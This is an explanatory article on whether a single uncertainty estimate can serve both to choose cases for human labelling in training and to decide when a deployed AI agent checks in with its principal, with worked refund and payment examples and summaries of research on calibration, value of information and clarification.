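# Using one uncertainty estimate to choose training labels and to decide when an AI agent checks in

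## Two decisions that depend on how unsure an AI system is

Many AI systems can give a number for how unsure they are about each case they handle. Engineers use this number during training to help choose which cases people should label, and after deployment to help decide when the system should stop and ask someone. Whether one estimate can serve both of these similar-looking uses depends on what each decision requires of it.

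Suppose an assistant handles refunds for an online shop. During training it has 10,000 old requests, and the shop can pay staff to label 500 of them "refund" or "refuse", so the assistant has to choose which 500. A year later it handles live requests and can pay out money. A customer wants a refund on an engraved watch that arrived scratched. The shop's rules give grounds for both paying and refusing, and managers have decided such cases both ways. The assistant can pay, refuse, or refer the case to the manager. Both times it is choosing cases for human attention, and being unsure about a case seems like a good reason to choose it. The staff's labels help the assistant decide later requests, while the manager's answer helps it decide this one. The value of information (how much better a decision is likely to be after an answer than before it) can therefore differ between the two, even for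 the same request.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as calling tools or controlling a robot. The refund assistant becomes an agent once it can issue payments and send emails. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from, here the shop. A label query is a request during training for a human to label, compare or demonstrate a case so that the system learns from it. A check-in is a pause by a deployed agent to ask its principal for information, approval or a decision. An uncertainty signal is the number on which either request is based, and a trigger is the rule that turns that number into a decision to ask, usually a threshold such as "ask whenever the estimated chance of being right is below 90%".

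An agent may check in to ask for clarification (which of two orders did the manager mean?), to get approval for something it is about to do, or to hand over the decision itself, which is a deferral. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used Claude to sort the agent's stops by reason. Of those stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to get diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Not every check-in begins with doubt, since an agent may be certain that it lacks a password. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic took this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. But the higher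 rate doesn't show whether the agent stops at the right moments, and Anthropic granted that it may not.

### Active learning and selective prediction

Researchers study the training decision as active learning, in which the system chooses which cases humans label. Settles (2009) described the usual cycle in *Active Learning Literature Survey*. A model learns from a few labelled cases, scans a large pool of unlabelled ones, sends a human those it is least sure about, adds the answers to its training data and repeats. Choosing cases this way is called uncertainty sampling. In a toy problem with 400 points in two clusters, a model reached an accuracy of 0.7 when trained on 30 randomly chosen labels and 0.9 when trained on 30 chosen near its own dividing line. The gain was smaller on real text, where a model sorting baseball posts from hockey posts scored 0.81 after 30 labels with uncertainty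 sampling and 0.73 without.

Researchers have since used the method to train language-model assistants. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answered each prompt, and a reward model (a model trained on preference judgements to score an AI system's behaviour) estimated the quality of every answer along with a margin of error. Those estimates were used to choose which two answers an annotator should compare. The resulting training data matched or beat data from fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the annotations. The annotator was a large language model, so the saving in human labour is an extrapolation. The two best selection rules favoured pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, rather than the most uncertain pairs, and used the uncertainty to decide which gaps were plausible.

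The closest formal counterpart to the decision in use is selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier *h* and a confidence score *g*. For a case *x*, it outputs *h(x)* if *g(x)* is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Raising τ lowers coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, in the hope of raising accuracy on those that do. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set a tolerable error rate, and the system rejected as many cases as necessary to meet it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their method answered almost 60% of the pictures and could guarantee, with 99.9%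 probability, that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses for at most 2% of those answered. An agent's check-in is more complicated because it comes in the middle of a task, when earlier steps may already have changed something, and the answer may be a new instruction rather than a label.

### What kind of unsure, and how far to trust the number

A person who knows no Swahili would give even odds on whether the word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", and the same odds on whether a coin will land heads or tails. A dictionary would resolve the first uncertainty, but no book would resolve the second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this example to separate two parts of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that remains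 however much training data of the same kind one collects. Total uncertainty is both together, measured as the loss the system expects on a case. They observe that if a system must answer at once, the source of the uncertainty may not matter. It matters when the system can refuse, delay or gather data, which are the options considered here.

The words "of the same kind" matter in that definition because a different kind of information may still remove the doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap too much to separate on one measurement can be cleanly separated once the learner sees a second. Similarly, if the shop's manager writes "refund the Smith order" and there are two Smith orders, the assistant could not learn which one the manager means from another million old requests, but it could find out by asking the manager one question. So doubt that counts as irreducible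 for training can be the easiest kind to remove with a check-in.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of success. Suppose the assistant decides ten refund requests and gets six right. If it gave each decision a confidence of 60%, it was perfectly calibrated on those ten, but its confidence was useless for choosing which ones to show the manager because every case had the same number. Now suppose it gave 97% to the six it got right and 92% to the four it got wrong. Its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 60%, so it was badly calibrated, but it ranked every correct decision above every wrong one. A manager with time to review four cases could pick the four with the lowest confidence and catch every mistake. If the assistant instead asked the manager only when its confidence was below 90%, it would never ask, and all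 four mistakes would go through.

Real systems can also be overconfident and still tend to give their correct answers higher probabilities than their wrong ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent class of models that pick from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. On 52 descriptions of patients with rheumatic and similar diseases, Microsoft-Decision-1 gave its chosen diagnosis an average probability of 73% but was right 40.4% of the time. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis still had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

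The same experiment shows how this affects a fixed trigger. The researchers accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.90 and deferred the rest to a clinician. This rule accepted 15 of Microsoft-Decision-1's 52 diagnoses, and only 11 of the 15 were right. It accepted five from Clef, a model from Cloudflare, and all five were right. For a third model, Jev, 98.5% of the accepted answers were right on exam questions, compared with 84.6% on patient descriptions. Underconfidence caused the rule to defer correct answers. On the Spanish exam questions, it deferred 37 answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and 34 of those were correct. The samples are small, but a probability of 0.90 clearly meant different things across models and tasks.

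Engineers can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't fix a bad ranking. Rabanser and Papernot point out that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the same cases in the most confident 60%, or any other share, so selective accuracy at that coverage doesn't change. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, the most common correction, improved calibration but barely changed selective performance. Averaging five independently trained networks did improve selective performance, because averaging can change the order. A team that only wants the 500 most doubtful cases for its annotators can therefore use a badly scaled signal, but a team that tells a live agent to "ask below 90%" needs calibrated scores.

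### Where the idea of sharing comes from

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, gives an early and clear description of using uncertainty estimates for both decisions. It proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback, then training an agent to score highly under that model. A short passage on uncertainty lists two benefits of a reward model that estimates how uncertain its scores are. During training, these estimates could help to pick the most informative situations for human feedback. When uncertainty is large, for instance on inputs unlike the training data, the agent could defer to the human or fall back on cautious behaviour.

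Leike and colleagues connected active learning with methods that separate epistemic from irreducible uncertainty, and cautious decision-making with calibration. An estimate can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without being calibrated, and vice versa. They also warned that the deep-learning methods available in 2018 gave estimates too poor to handle unfamiliar situations reliably. Researchers have since measured the quality of reward models' uncertainty estimates. The warning concerns distribution shift, a difference between the cases seen in training and those met in use. It matters most for deferral, because unfamiliar cases are where people most want an agent to ask.

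### Four ways to build it

"Using one estimate for both" can mean several things, and arguments about it become confused when people have different meanings in mind. Suppose the refund assistant consists of five models trained slightly differently, each giving its own probability that a refund is due. For the scratched watch, all five give 50%. For a gift card, which the shop has just started selling, they give 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average is 50% for both requests, but the models disagree only about the gift card.

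1. One score with one threshold. The assistant computes a single number, say how close the average is to 50%, and the same cut-off triggers label queries in training and check-ins in use. The watch and the gift card get the same score, so the assistant asks about both or about neither.
2. One score with two thresholds. The number is the same but the cut-offs differ. In training the assistant might send out for labelling anything with an average between 30% and 70%, because labels are cheap, and in use ask only between 45% and 55%, because the manager is busy. The order of cases is still common to both uses, and no choice of cut-offs will put the gift card ahead of the watch in the labelling queue.
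3. One set of beliefs from which the assistant computes two quantities. The five models stay, but disagreement among them picks the labels, while the average, together with the money at stake, triggers check-ins. Now the gift card goes to the annotators first, since a label there would teach the models something, and both requests can still go to the manager.
4. Two separate estimators. The five models pick the labels, and a different model, with its own training on records of the assistant's past mistakes, triggers the check-ins.

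KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is the clearest case of one score with one threshold. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an undated article on a wiki about AI alignment, explains it with a hundred experts, one of whom predicts well. The learner compares the predictions of the experts who have done well so far. If the predictions are close together, it gives one of them as its answer. If not, it outputs "don't know" and is then told the right answer. Outputting "don't know" both withholds a risky prediction and obtains a label, so training and use are one process. However, according to Arbital, it is hard to prove that such learning is possible for anything much more complex than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

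Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) found in *ASPEST* that active learning and selective prediction had developed separately, and proposed using a small labelling budget to make a classifier better at abstaining. They kept the rule for choosing which cases to label separate from the score and threshold for deciding whether to answer. Their experiments support this separation. When they chose uncertain cases near the classifier's decision boundary, the retrained classifier was fairly accurate but overconfident, and it answered cases it got wrong. Choosing varied cases instead avoided the overconfidence but lowered accuracy. Training on the chosen labels changes the model, and so changes the uncertainty estimate later used to decide when to defer. A selection rule that looks ideal for training can therefore make that estimate unreliable for deferral.

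Sharing one estimate still has practical advantages. Developers have only one estimator to build and audit, and any improvement to it helps both decisions, as Leike and colleagues hoped. The manager's answers to check-ins can also go back into the training data as labels for the kinds of cases the assistant found hard. But sharing also means that one error in the estimate can defeat both checks. If the assistant is wrong but fully confident about some type of request, that type goes neither to the annotators in training nor to the manager in use. A second estimator might catch the mistake, unless it learned the same overconfidence from the same data.

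## What an answer is worth, now and later

Using one estimate to choose training labels and to decide when an agent checks in makes sense only if both decisions depend on the same quantity. In decision theory, you can find the quantity each decision depends on by comparing the expected outcome with an answer to the expected outcome without it. This method goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

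### The value of asking before acting

Suppose the shop's assistant now pays bills as well as refunds. The manager writes "pay Harris the £400 we owe them", but the shop has two suppliers called Harris, one selling boxes and one selling ribbon. Judging by recent orders, the assistant puts a 95% chance on the box supplier and 5% on the ribbon supplier. Nobody can recover money sent to the wrong firm, so a mistake costs £400. Asking the manager costs £2 in time and attention, though this is hard to measure in practice.

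1. Find the value of acting now. The assistant's best choice is to pay the box supplier, which has a 5% chance of losing £400. Its expected loss is £20.
2. Find the value of acting after each possible answer. Whichever supplier the manager names, the assistant pays that one and loses nothing, so its expected loss after asking is zero.
3. Take the difference. The answer is worth £20.
4. Subtract the cost of asking. That leaves £18, so the assistant should ask.

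Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write these steps in a general form. Let θ be whatever the agent doesn't know, *b*(θ) the probability it gives each possibility, and *U*(θ, *a*) how well action *a* turns out if θ is true. Acting now is worth

*V*(*b*) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

If the agent asks a question *q* and hears the answer *y*, its beliefs change from *b* to *b*′ and its best action is then worth *V*(*b*′). It can't know beforehand which answer it will hear, so it weights each by its probability:

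value after asking = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*′).

The value of information is this sum minus *V*(*b*). The agent picks the question with the highest value of information after subtracting the cost *c* of asking. If that result is zero or less, the agent acts without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, ignoring any burden of asking, an answer can never lower the expected value. The agent's beliefs after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, equal its current beliefs, so any fixed action has the same expected value before and after asking. An agent that can choose its action after hearing the answer does at least as well, and does better if some answer would make it switch. The proof assumes that the agent interprets answers correctly and that asking doesn't change which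 actions are available.

An answer is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. Suppose the manager is away and the assistant can ask only a colleague who remembers such things correctly nine times out of ten. If the colleague says "the ribbon supplier", either the colleague is right (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045) or the manager meant the box supplier and the colleague has misremembered (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). The box supplier is still about twice as likely, so the assistant would pay the same firm whatever the colleague said, and it should save the £2. The colleague would have to be right more than 95% of the time to change the assistant's decision.

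When there are two options and the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of a mistake and *c* is the cost of asking. In other words, *p* must be greater than *c*/*L*. For the payment, *c*/*L* is £2/£400, or 0.5%, so the assistant should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure. At the same cost of asking, the trigger "ask below 90%" is correct only for mistakes that cost £20. Anyone who sets a fixed confidence threshold is therefore assuming a particular cost for mistakes, perhaps without meaning to.

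With a threshold as high as 99.5%, the assistant's probabilities need to be well calibrated near certainty. If an overconfident assistant were 99.9% sure of the box supplier, it would value the manager's answer at 40p and pay without asking, even though the real expected loss was still £20.

### The value of a label

A label on an old refund request can improve only later decisions. For each future case, one can compare the assistant's expected loss with its present training against its expected loss after it has learned the label. Averaging over the labels the human might give, and adding up over all future cases, gives

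value of a label = Σ (expected loss on future case *i* without the label − expected loss with it).

This calculation repeats the one for the Harris payment for every decision that the label might change. Many labels would change no decisions, such as another example of an ordinary late-delivery refund when the assistant already handles those correctly. *Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) used decision theory to direct human labelling effort to where it would most improve a classifier.

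An answer's total value, now and later, is harder to calculate than the value of a check-in alone, because it depends on how often similar cases will come up. Foster Provost, of New York University, and a co-author studied this problem in systems that classify a stream of web pages carrying advertisements. Such a system can buy a human label for a page instead of relying on its own prediction, and the label is useful again whenever the page reappears. Some pages reappear far more often than others, and nobody knows the rates in advance, so their method estimates them as pages arrive.

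A label's value also depends on how long it stays accurate. *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007) points out that labelled data can become invalid over time, and can become useful again if old conditions return. A label's future value therefore needs discounting, more heavily where habits or rules change often.

### Three questions for the manager

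An agent that can both use an answer now and learn from it should ask a question when the gain now plus the gain later is greater than the cost of asking. We can compare the Harris payment with two other questions that also cost £2 each to ask.

The first question is whether to put the day or the month first in the dates of a stock spreadsheet. The assistant filling it in has no idea which the manager wants. A wrong date costs £1 to fix, and the same question will come up 500 more times. The second question is which of two products to feature in the weekly newsletter. The manager chooses afresh each week, and past choices don't help predict the next one. Preparing the wrong product costs £10.

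| Question | Chance the best guess is wrong | Cost of a mistake | Gain now | Gain later | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris payment | 5% | £400 | £20 | £0 | 0.29 bits |
| Date format | 50% | £1 | £0.50 | about £250 | 1 bit |
| Newsletter | 50% | £10 | £5 | £0 | 1 bit |

Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options. It is zero when one option is certain and one bit when two options are equally likely. Sorting by entropy puts the Harris payment last, although it needs a check-in more than either of the others. Changing the threshold won't help, because any threshold low enough to trigger a check-in for the payment also triggers one for the date format, which costs £2 and saves 50p if the assistant forgets the answer. Entropy is no better for choosing labels. It ranks the date format and the newsletter equally, though the answer about dates is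 worth about £250 in later work and the one about the newsletter is worth nothing. Sorting by confidence would lead to the same errors because it gives the same order.

Using one score for both decisions is a problem, even with two thresholds, because these gains depend on more than uncertainty. They also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, how often the question will return, and whether today's answer will still hold. The system can still use one set of beliefs for both decisions if it combines them with those facts separately for each. The problem is worse when those facts vary widely. If every refund were worth about £30 and every kind of request came up equally often, ranking cases by their chance of error alone would give nearly the right order for check-ins. That ranking would be unreliable for an agent that edits spreadsheets and also makes payments, because mistakes in the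 two tasks can do very different amounts of harm.

### An agent that remembers

A label query on an old request helps only with later decisions, and a check-in by an agent that forgets the answer helps only with the current one. If an agent stores answers and applies them, the same question can help with both, so the two calculations become one. In the date format example, an agent that ignored the later gain would compare the 50p cost of not asking with the £2 cost of asking, and decide not to ask on each of the 501 occasions. Its mistakes would cost about £250, whereas asking once would have cost £2.

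Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, built this longer view into BusyBody, a program that learns to predict how disruptive it would be to interrupt its user. Their version keeps adding labelled cases while it is in use. For each possible addition, it weighs the burden of getting the label against the long-term benefit.

Information can also flow the other way, from the training records to the case at hand. In *Breaking Boundaries* (2009), Kapoor and Horvitz consider a doctor who could learn more about a patient by ordering a painful test, or by filling gaps in the records of earlier patients and retraining the diagnostic model. Usually a model stays fixed once diagnosis begins. Kapoor and Horvitz treated its parameters as uncertain and averaged over them, so the predicted diagnosis depended directly on every entry in the old records as well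 as on the patient's own. Their program could then estimate how much each missing entry, in the old records or the patient's own, would reduce entropy about the diagnosis per unit of cost. It obtained the entry with the highest estimate and repeated the process.

They tested this on artificial data, on 48 lymph-node cases and on the voting records of 435 members of the US House of Representatives. Buying from both sources gave the best accuracy for the money in all three tests. In the lymph-node test, old diagnoses were so informative that buying entries at random beat spending only on the present patient. But by the end of that test, the combined method had bought much the same labels as a method restricted to training data, and it performed about as well. The experiments don't fully test check-ins, because the program could never buy the correct label for the case at hand, which is what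 a check-in usually provides. The program also valued entries by entropy, so it would have undervalued the Harris payment.

Remembering an answer has risks. Suppose the manager has a 1% chance of changing the preferred date format after each use, and the assistant notices any change and goes back to guessing. The later value of one answer then falls from about £250 to about £49. If the assistant failed to notice the change, it would confidently get every later date wrong. It could also mistake a one-off answer for a lasting preference. If it treated this week's newsletter choice as permanent, it would stop asking and lose an average of £5 a week to save £2.

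### When the person may be wrong too

The manager's answers so far have been correct, which is reasonable when the question is what the manager wants. A deferral hands over a judgement, such as whether a scratched watch qualifies for a refund, and people get judgements wrong. Researchers study this choice as learning to defer. Since either party may make a mistake, the agent should hand over a case when

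the agent's expected loss > the human's expected loss + the cost of asking.

The rule needs to include the human's loss because handing over a decision can increase the expected loss. If the assistant hands the Harris payment over entirely to the colleague whose memory is right 90% of the time, the expected loss rises from £20 to £40. Listening to the colleague could not raise it, because the assistant could ignore the advice. If the colleague were right 99% of the time, the expected loss would fall to £4, and handing over would be worth the £2.

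*Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the agent's expected loss on a case for both purposes. Cases with a high expected loss would go to annotators in training, and cases above a threshold would go to an expert in use. By the rule above, that threshold should be the expert's own expected loss plus the cost of asking. A single threshold therefore works only if the expert's expected loss is about the same on every case. Suppose the assistant expects to lose £12 on the scratched watch and £12 on a disputed gift card. If the manager would lose £11 on the watch, because the shop's rules conflict, and £1 on the gift card, then only the gift card is worth handing over. As a guide to labelling, expected loss has the weakness already seen with the newsletter, where the assistant's loss stays at £5 however many old choices it studies.

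The agent's loss is hard to estimate. Vasilyev and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One trains a separate model to predict the classifier's losses, and the other calculates the expected loss from estimated probabilities for each class. For a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best loss-predicting model was off by 1.09 on average. Calculating the loss from a much stronger network's probabilities reduced the error to 0.28, but using the classifier's own probabilities reduced it only to 0.96. An agent that must judge itself without a stronger model is in the same position as the weak classifier.

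A high chance of failure isn't enough reason to hand over the decision either. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters partway through a task is whether acting differently now would change the outcome. They call this the intervention advantage. If the supplier's bank is offline, the payment will fail whoever decides. The manager's expected loss is as high as the agent's, so the agent gains nothing by asking.

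### Testing the calculation on language-model agents

The formulas require a list of possibilities, a probability for each, and a prediction of what the user would say. Dong and colleagues get all of these from the language model that runs the agent, with no extra training. The model assigns a probability to each candidate answer in a given set and proposes a few questions that users can answer with yes or no or from a short list. For each question, the model predicts the reply it would get if each candidate were true. The program then adds each possible reply to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities again. It uses these estimates to calculate the value of information for each question, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question. Otherwise, it commits to its best action. After the user replies, the process repeats,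 up to a maximum number of questions.

They tried the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks.

- In a game of 20 questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point.
- In a medical version based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to pick one of 15 diseases, for 10 points.
- In flight recommendation, it saw a user's choices over five rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.
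- In online shopping, it had to buy the right product after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

Dong and colleagues compared their method, which calculates the value of information, with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used the best ones for the comparison. By their count, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the clearest example, GPT-4.1 played both guessing games and lost 0.01 points for each question it asked. Their method scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold, 90%, scored 11.49.

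Two games show how the stakes affect when an agent stops asking questions. In the medical game, the agent's stated confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but its leading diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, was wrong. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there. This agent continued because the value of another question was still 0.70 points, against a penalty of 0.05, and it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, at only 55% confidence, because with one point at stake, another question was no longer worth the penalty. The agent with the 90% threshold continued to question 17.

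The new method's advantage over thresholds is less secure than it looks from the headline scores. A score in the combined game is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus a penalty for the questions asked. The new method earned its extra points by asking more questions, about 12 per animal and eight per diagnosis, while the threshold agent asked about eight and six. An agent that always asked 20 questions per animal and ten per diagnosis did better than both, with 14.40. Threshold scores rose from 4.67 at 50% to 9.89 at 70% and 11.49 at 90%, the highest setting listed, so a stricter threshold might have closed some of the gap. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, though, the new method scored 9.07, ahead of both the best fixed number of questions (8.30) and the best threshold (7.84).

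Gemini did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected gain is greater than the penalty. Gemini probably overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues also report two different scores, 8.64 and 7.38, for what appears to be the same Gemini condition, so its narrower wins deserve little weight.

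Some likely causes are in the method. The model supplies both the beliefs and the imagined replies, so a mistaken belief distorts the estimated value of the question that might correct it. Dong and colleagues found the probabilities fairly well calibrated for animals and less so for diseases. The experiments also gave the agent a complete list of candidates. If the manager meant a third supplier called Harris whom the assistant had forgotten, the assistant would leave out that possibility when calculating the value of asking.

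The researchers also supplied the stakes, which were 1 and 10 points. In the shop, the assistant would have to estimate for itself the cost of paying the wrong Harris, which is £400. If it guessed £30, it would value the answer at £1.50 and wouldn't ask.

The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose a refund is due only if an item is both unworn and less than 30 days old, each with an independent 50% chance, and that a wrong decision either way costs £10. With no information, the agent refuses the refund, at an expected loss of £2.50. If it learns that the item is unworn, the expected loss rises to £5 whether it refunds or refuses, and if it learns that the item is worn, the loss is zero. The average is still £2.50, so asking about wear first seems worthless, as does asking about age first. Yet asking about wear and then, if the item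 is unworn, about age would remove the whole £2.50 loss. At £1 a question, that plan would cost £1.50 on average, but the agent would not follow it because the first question seems worthless by itself.

### Value compared with information gain

Dong and colleagues compared their method with threshold agents that differed from it both in how they formed beliefs and in when they asked questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with their method, REVOIR. It keeps about five guesses at what the user means, gives each a weight, and simulates the user's reply under each. They also built a version that used the same process but chose questions by how much they would reduce entropy. This amounts to assuming that sharper beliefs are the goal, whatever the agent does with them.

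On ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model and no chance for the user to correct the final answer, REVOIR's answers reached a quality of 0.55 out of 1 after an average of 5.6 questions. The entropy version never passed 0.54, even when it asked nine. With GPT-5.4-mini, the entropy-based methods nearly matched REVOIR's quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. So the same beliefs led to different behaviour depending on what the agent calculated from them, and the main benefit of REVOIR was fewer interruptions. With the small Llama model, a majority vote over 20 attempts scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.56, with about as many questions but much more computation.

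REVOIR also allows for users who correct a wrong answer without being asked. Correction can be cheaper than asking first. If the assistant guesses the date format, it has a 50% chance of making a £1 mistake that costs the manager another £2 to point out. Guessing therefore costs £1.50 on average, against £2 for asking, and either way the assistant knows the format from then on. The £250 value of asking about dates therefore assumes that nobody would notice the mistakes. For the Harris payment, a correction would come too late. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct answers, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per task, the entropy version needed 6.9 at its best, and an agent that asked until its entropy was low enough needed 12.

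The test of REVOIR was a little closer to real use than Dong and colleagues' test, because the language model that played the user was different from the one the agent used to imagine replies. In 72 of 89 cases, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable. REVOIR still looks only one step ahead, and nobody has yet tested it with real users.

### Agents that fill in forms

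An agent that calls software tools can often identify exactly what information it lacks. To book a flight, it must fill in fields for the date, destination and class, and each field accepts only certain values. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) use these fields to calculate the value of a question. If a field has four possible values, each gets a probability of a quarter, and the probability of a complete call is the product of the probabilities of its field values. A question's value is the expected increase in the probability of the best call.

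This is easier to compute than Dong and colleagues' version, but it treats every wrong call as equally bad. Suppose a user says "cancel my subscription" and has three subscriptions, each of which the agent could pause or end for good. The six possible calls each have a probability of one sixth. Learning which subscription the user means would raise the best call's probability to one half, while learning whether to pause or end it would raise it only to one third, so the agent asks about the subscription first. But if a pause is easy to undo and a cancellation is permanent, asking whether to pause or end it may matter more. The penalty for asking is also simplified, since it applies only when the agent has already asked about the same field.

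Suri and colleagues tested their agent on requests about documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous requests, with GPT-4o, 59.7% of the agent's tool calls were fully correct, and it asked 1.39 questions per task. The best alternative, an agent whose instructions included the details of every field, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. On requests that already contained all the necessary details, their agent still asked an average of 1.08 questions, when the ideal was zero. Adding a penalty for repeated questions cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and hardly changed accuracy. Penalizing first questions too would be an obvious thing to try.

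They also used the same kind of belief to train a model on 9,000 examples in which it had to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. The reward for a correct tool call was larger when the model's belief in that call was strong, and the reward for a correct question was larger when no call stood out. With this reward, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 36.5% to 65.2% on a test of these choices, while one with 7 billion parameters reached only 45.1% with a reward that ignored belief. The examples were already labelled, so the experiment didn't test whether these beliefs could identify the cases most worth labelling.

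## Which measure of uncertainty suits which decision

A system can measure its uncertainty in many ways from the same set of beliefs. For a single refund request, the assistant could calculate the chance that its decision is wrong, the entropy of its probabilities, or how much its models disagree. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the right measure follows from the decision it is meant to inform, so nobody has to choose one by taste.

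### Uncertainty as an expected loss

Their measure of uncertainty is the expected loss from a system's best action, which was £20 for the Harris payment. It uses the earlier formula for the value of acting now, with losses in place of gains.

Several standard measures come out of that formula with different losses.

- **Squared error.** Suppose the assistant must tell a customer how many days a parcel will take, and a wrong guess costs the square of the error. If 2, 4 and 9 days are equally likely, the best guess is the mean, 5 days, and the expected loss is (9 + 1 + 16)/3, or about 8.7. This is the variance.
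- **Log loss.** Suppose it must instead state a probability for each outcome, and pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens. It does best by stating its real beliefs, and its expected loss is then their entropy.
- **Zero-one loss.** If it must pick one option and pays 1 for a wrong pick and nothing for a right one, its expected loss is the chance that its best guess is wrong.

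Two systems with the same beliefs but different losses should measure uncertainty differently. Entropy and the chance of error always put cases in the same order when there are only two options, but they can order them differently when there are more. Suppose an assistant forwards each message to one of five departments. For one message it gives two departments 50% each, and for another it gives one department 60% and the other four 10% each. The entropies are 1 bit and 1.77 bits, so an assistant that ranked messages by entropy would refer the second one to a person first. But it would have a 50% chance of misdirecting the first message and only a 40% chance of misdirecting the second.

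### Splitting the total

To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, a system needs some representation of the uncertainty about its own probabilities. An ensemble provides this because each model gives its own probabilities, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The system acts on their average, *p̄*. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses a split that works for any proper scoring rule, such as log loss or zero-one loss. A proper scoring rule is a loss that a forecaster can't expect to reduce by misreporting its beliefs.

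Total uncertainty is the system's expected loss when it acts on *p̄*. Aleatoric uncertainty is what its expected loss would be if it were told which model was right before acting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is how much being told would reduce the expected loss.

| | Log loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total | entropy of *p̄* | 1 − the largest probability in *p̄* |
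| Aleatoric | average entropy of the models' own probabilities | average of 1 − each model's largest probability |
| Epistemic | average divergence of each model from *p̄* | average of each model's largest probability − the probability it gives to the ensemble's choice |

The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

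Suppose the refund assistant has three models, and a customer returns headphones in an opened box. The models estimate the chance that a refund is due at 40%, 45% and 68%. The average is 51%, so the assistant would issue the refund.

1. Under zero-one loss, total uncertainty is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49.
2. If the assistant knew which model was right, it would refuse under the first two and refund under the third. Its chances of error would be 0.40, 0.45 and 0.32, which average 0.39. This is the aleatoric part.
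3. The epistemic part is 0.49 − 0.39 = 0.10.
4. Under log loss, the entropy of a 51% chance is almost exactly 1 bit. The three models' own entropies are 0.97, 0.99 and 0.90 bits, which average 0.96, so the epistemic part is 0.04 bits.

The next table adds the scratched watch and a coat that arrived in the wrong colour.

| Request | Models' chances of a refund | Total, zero-one | Epistemic, zero-one | Total, log loss | Epistemic, log loss |
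|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched watch | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Opened headphones | 40%, 45%, 68% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.00 bits | 0.04 bits |
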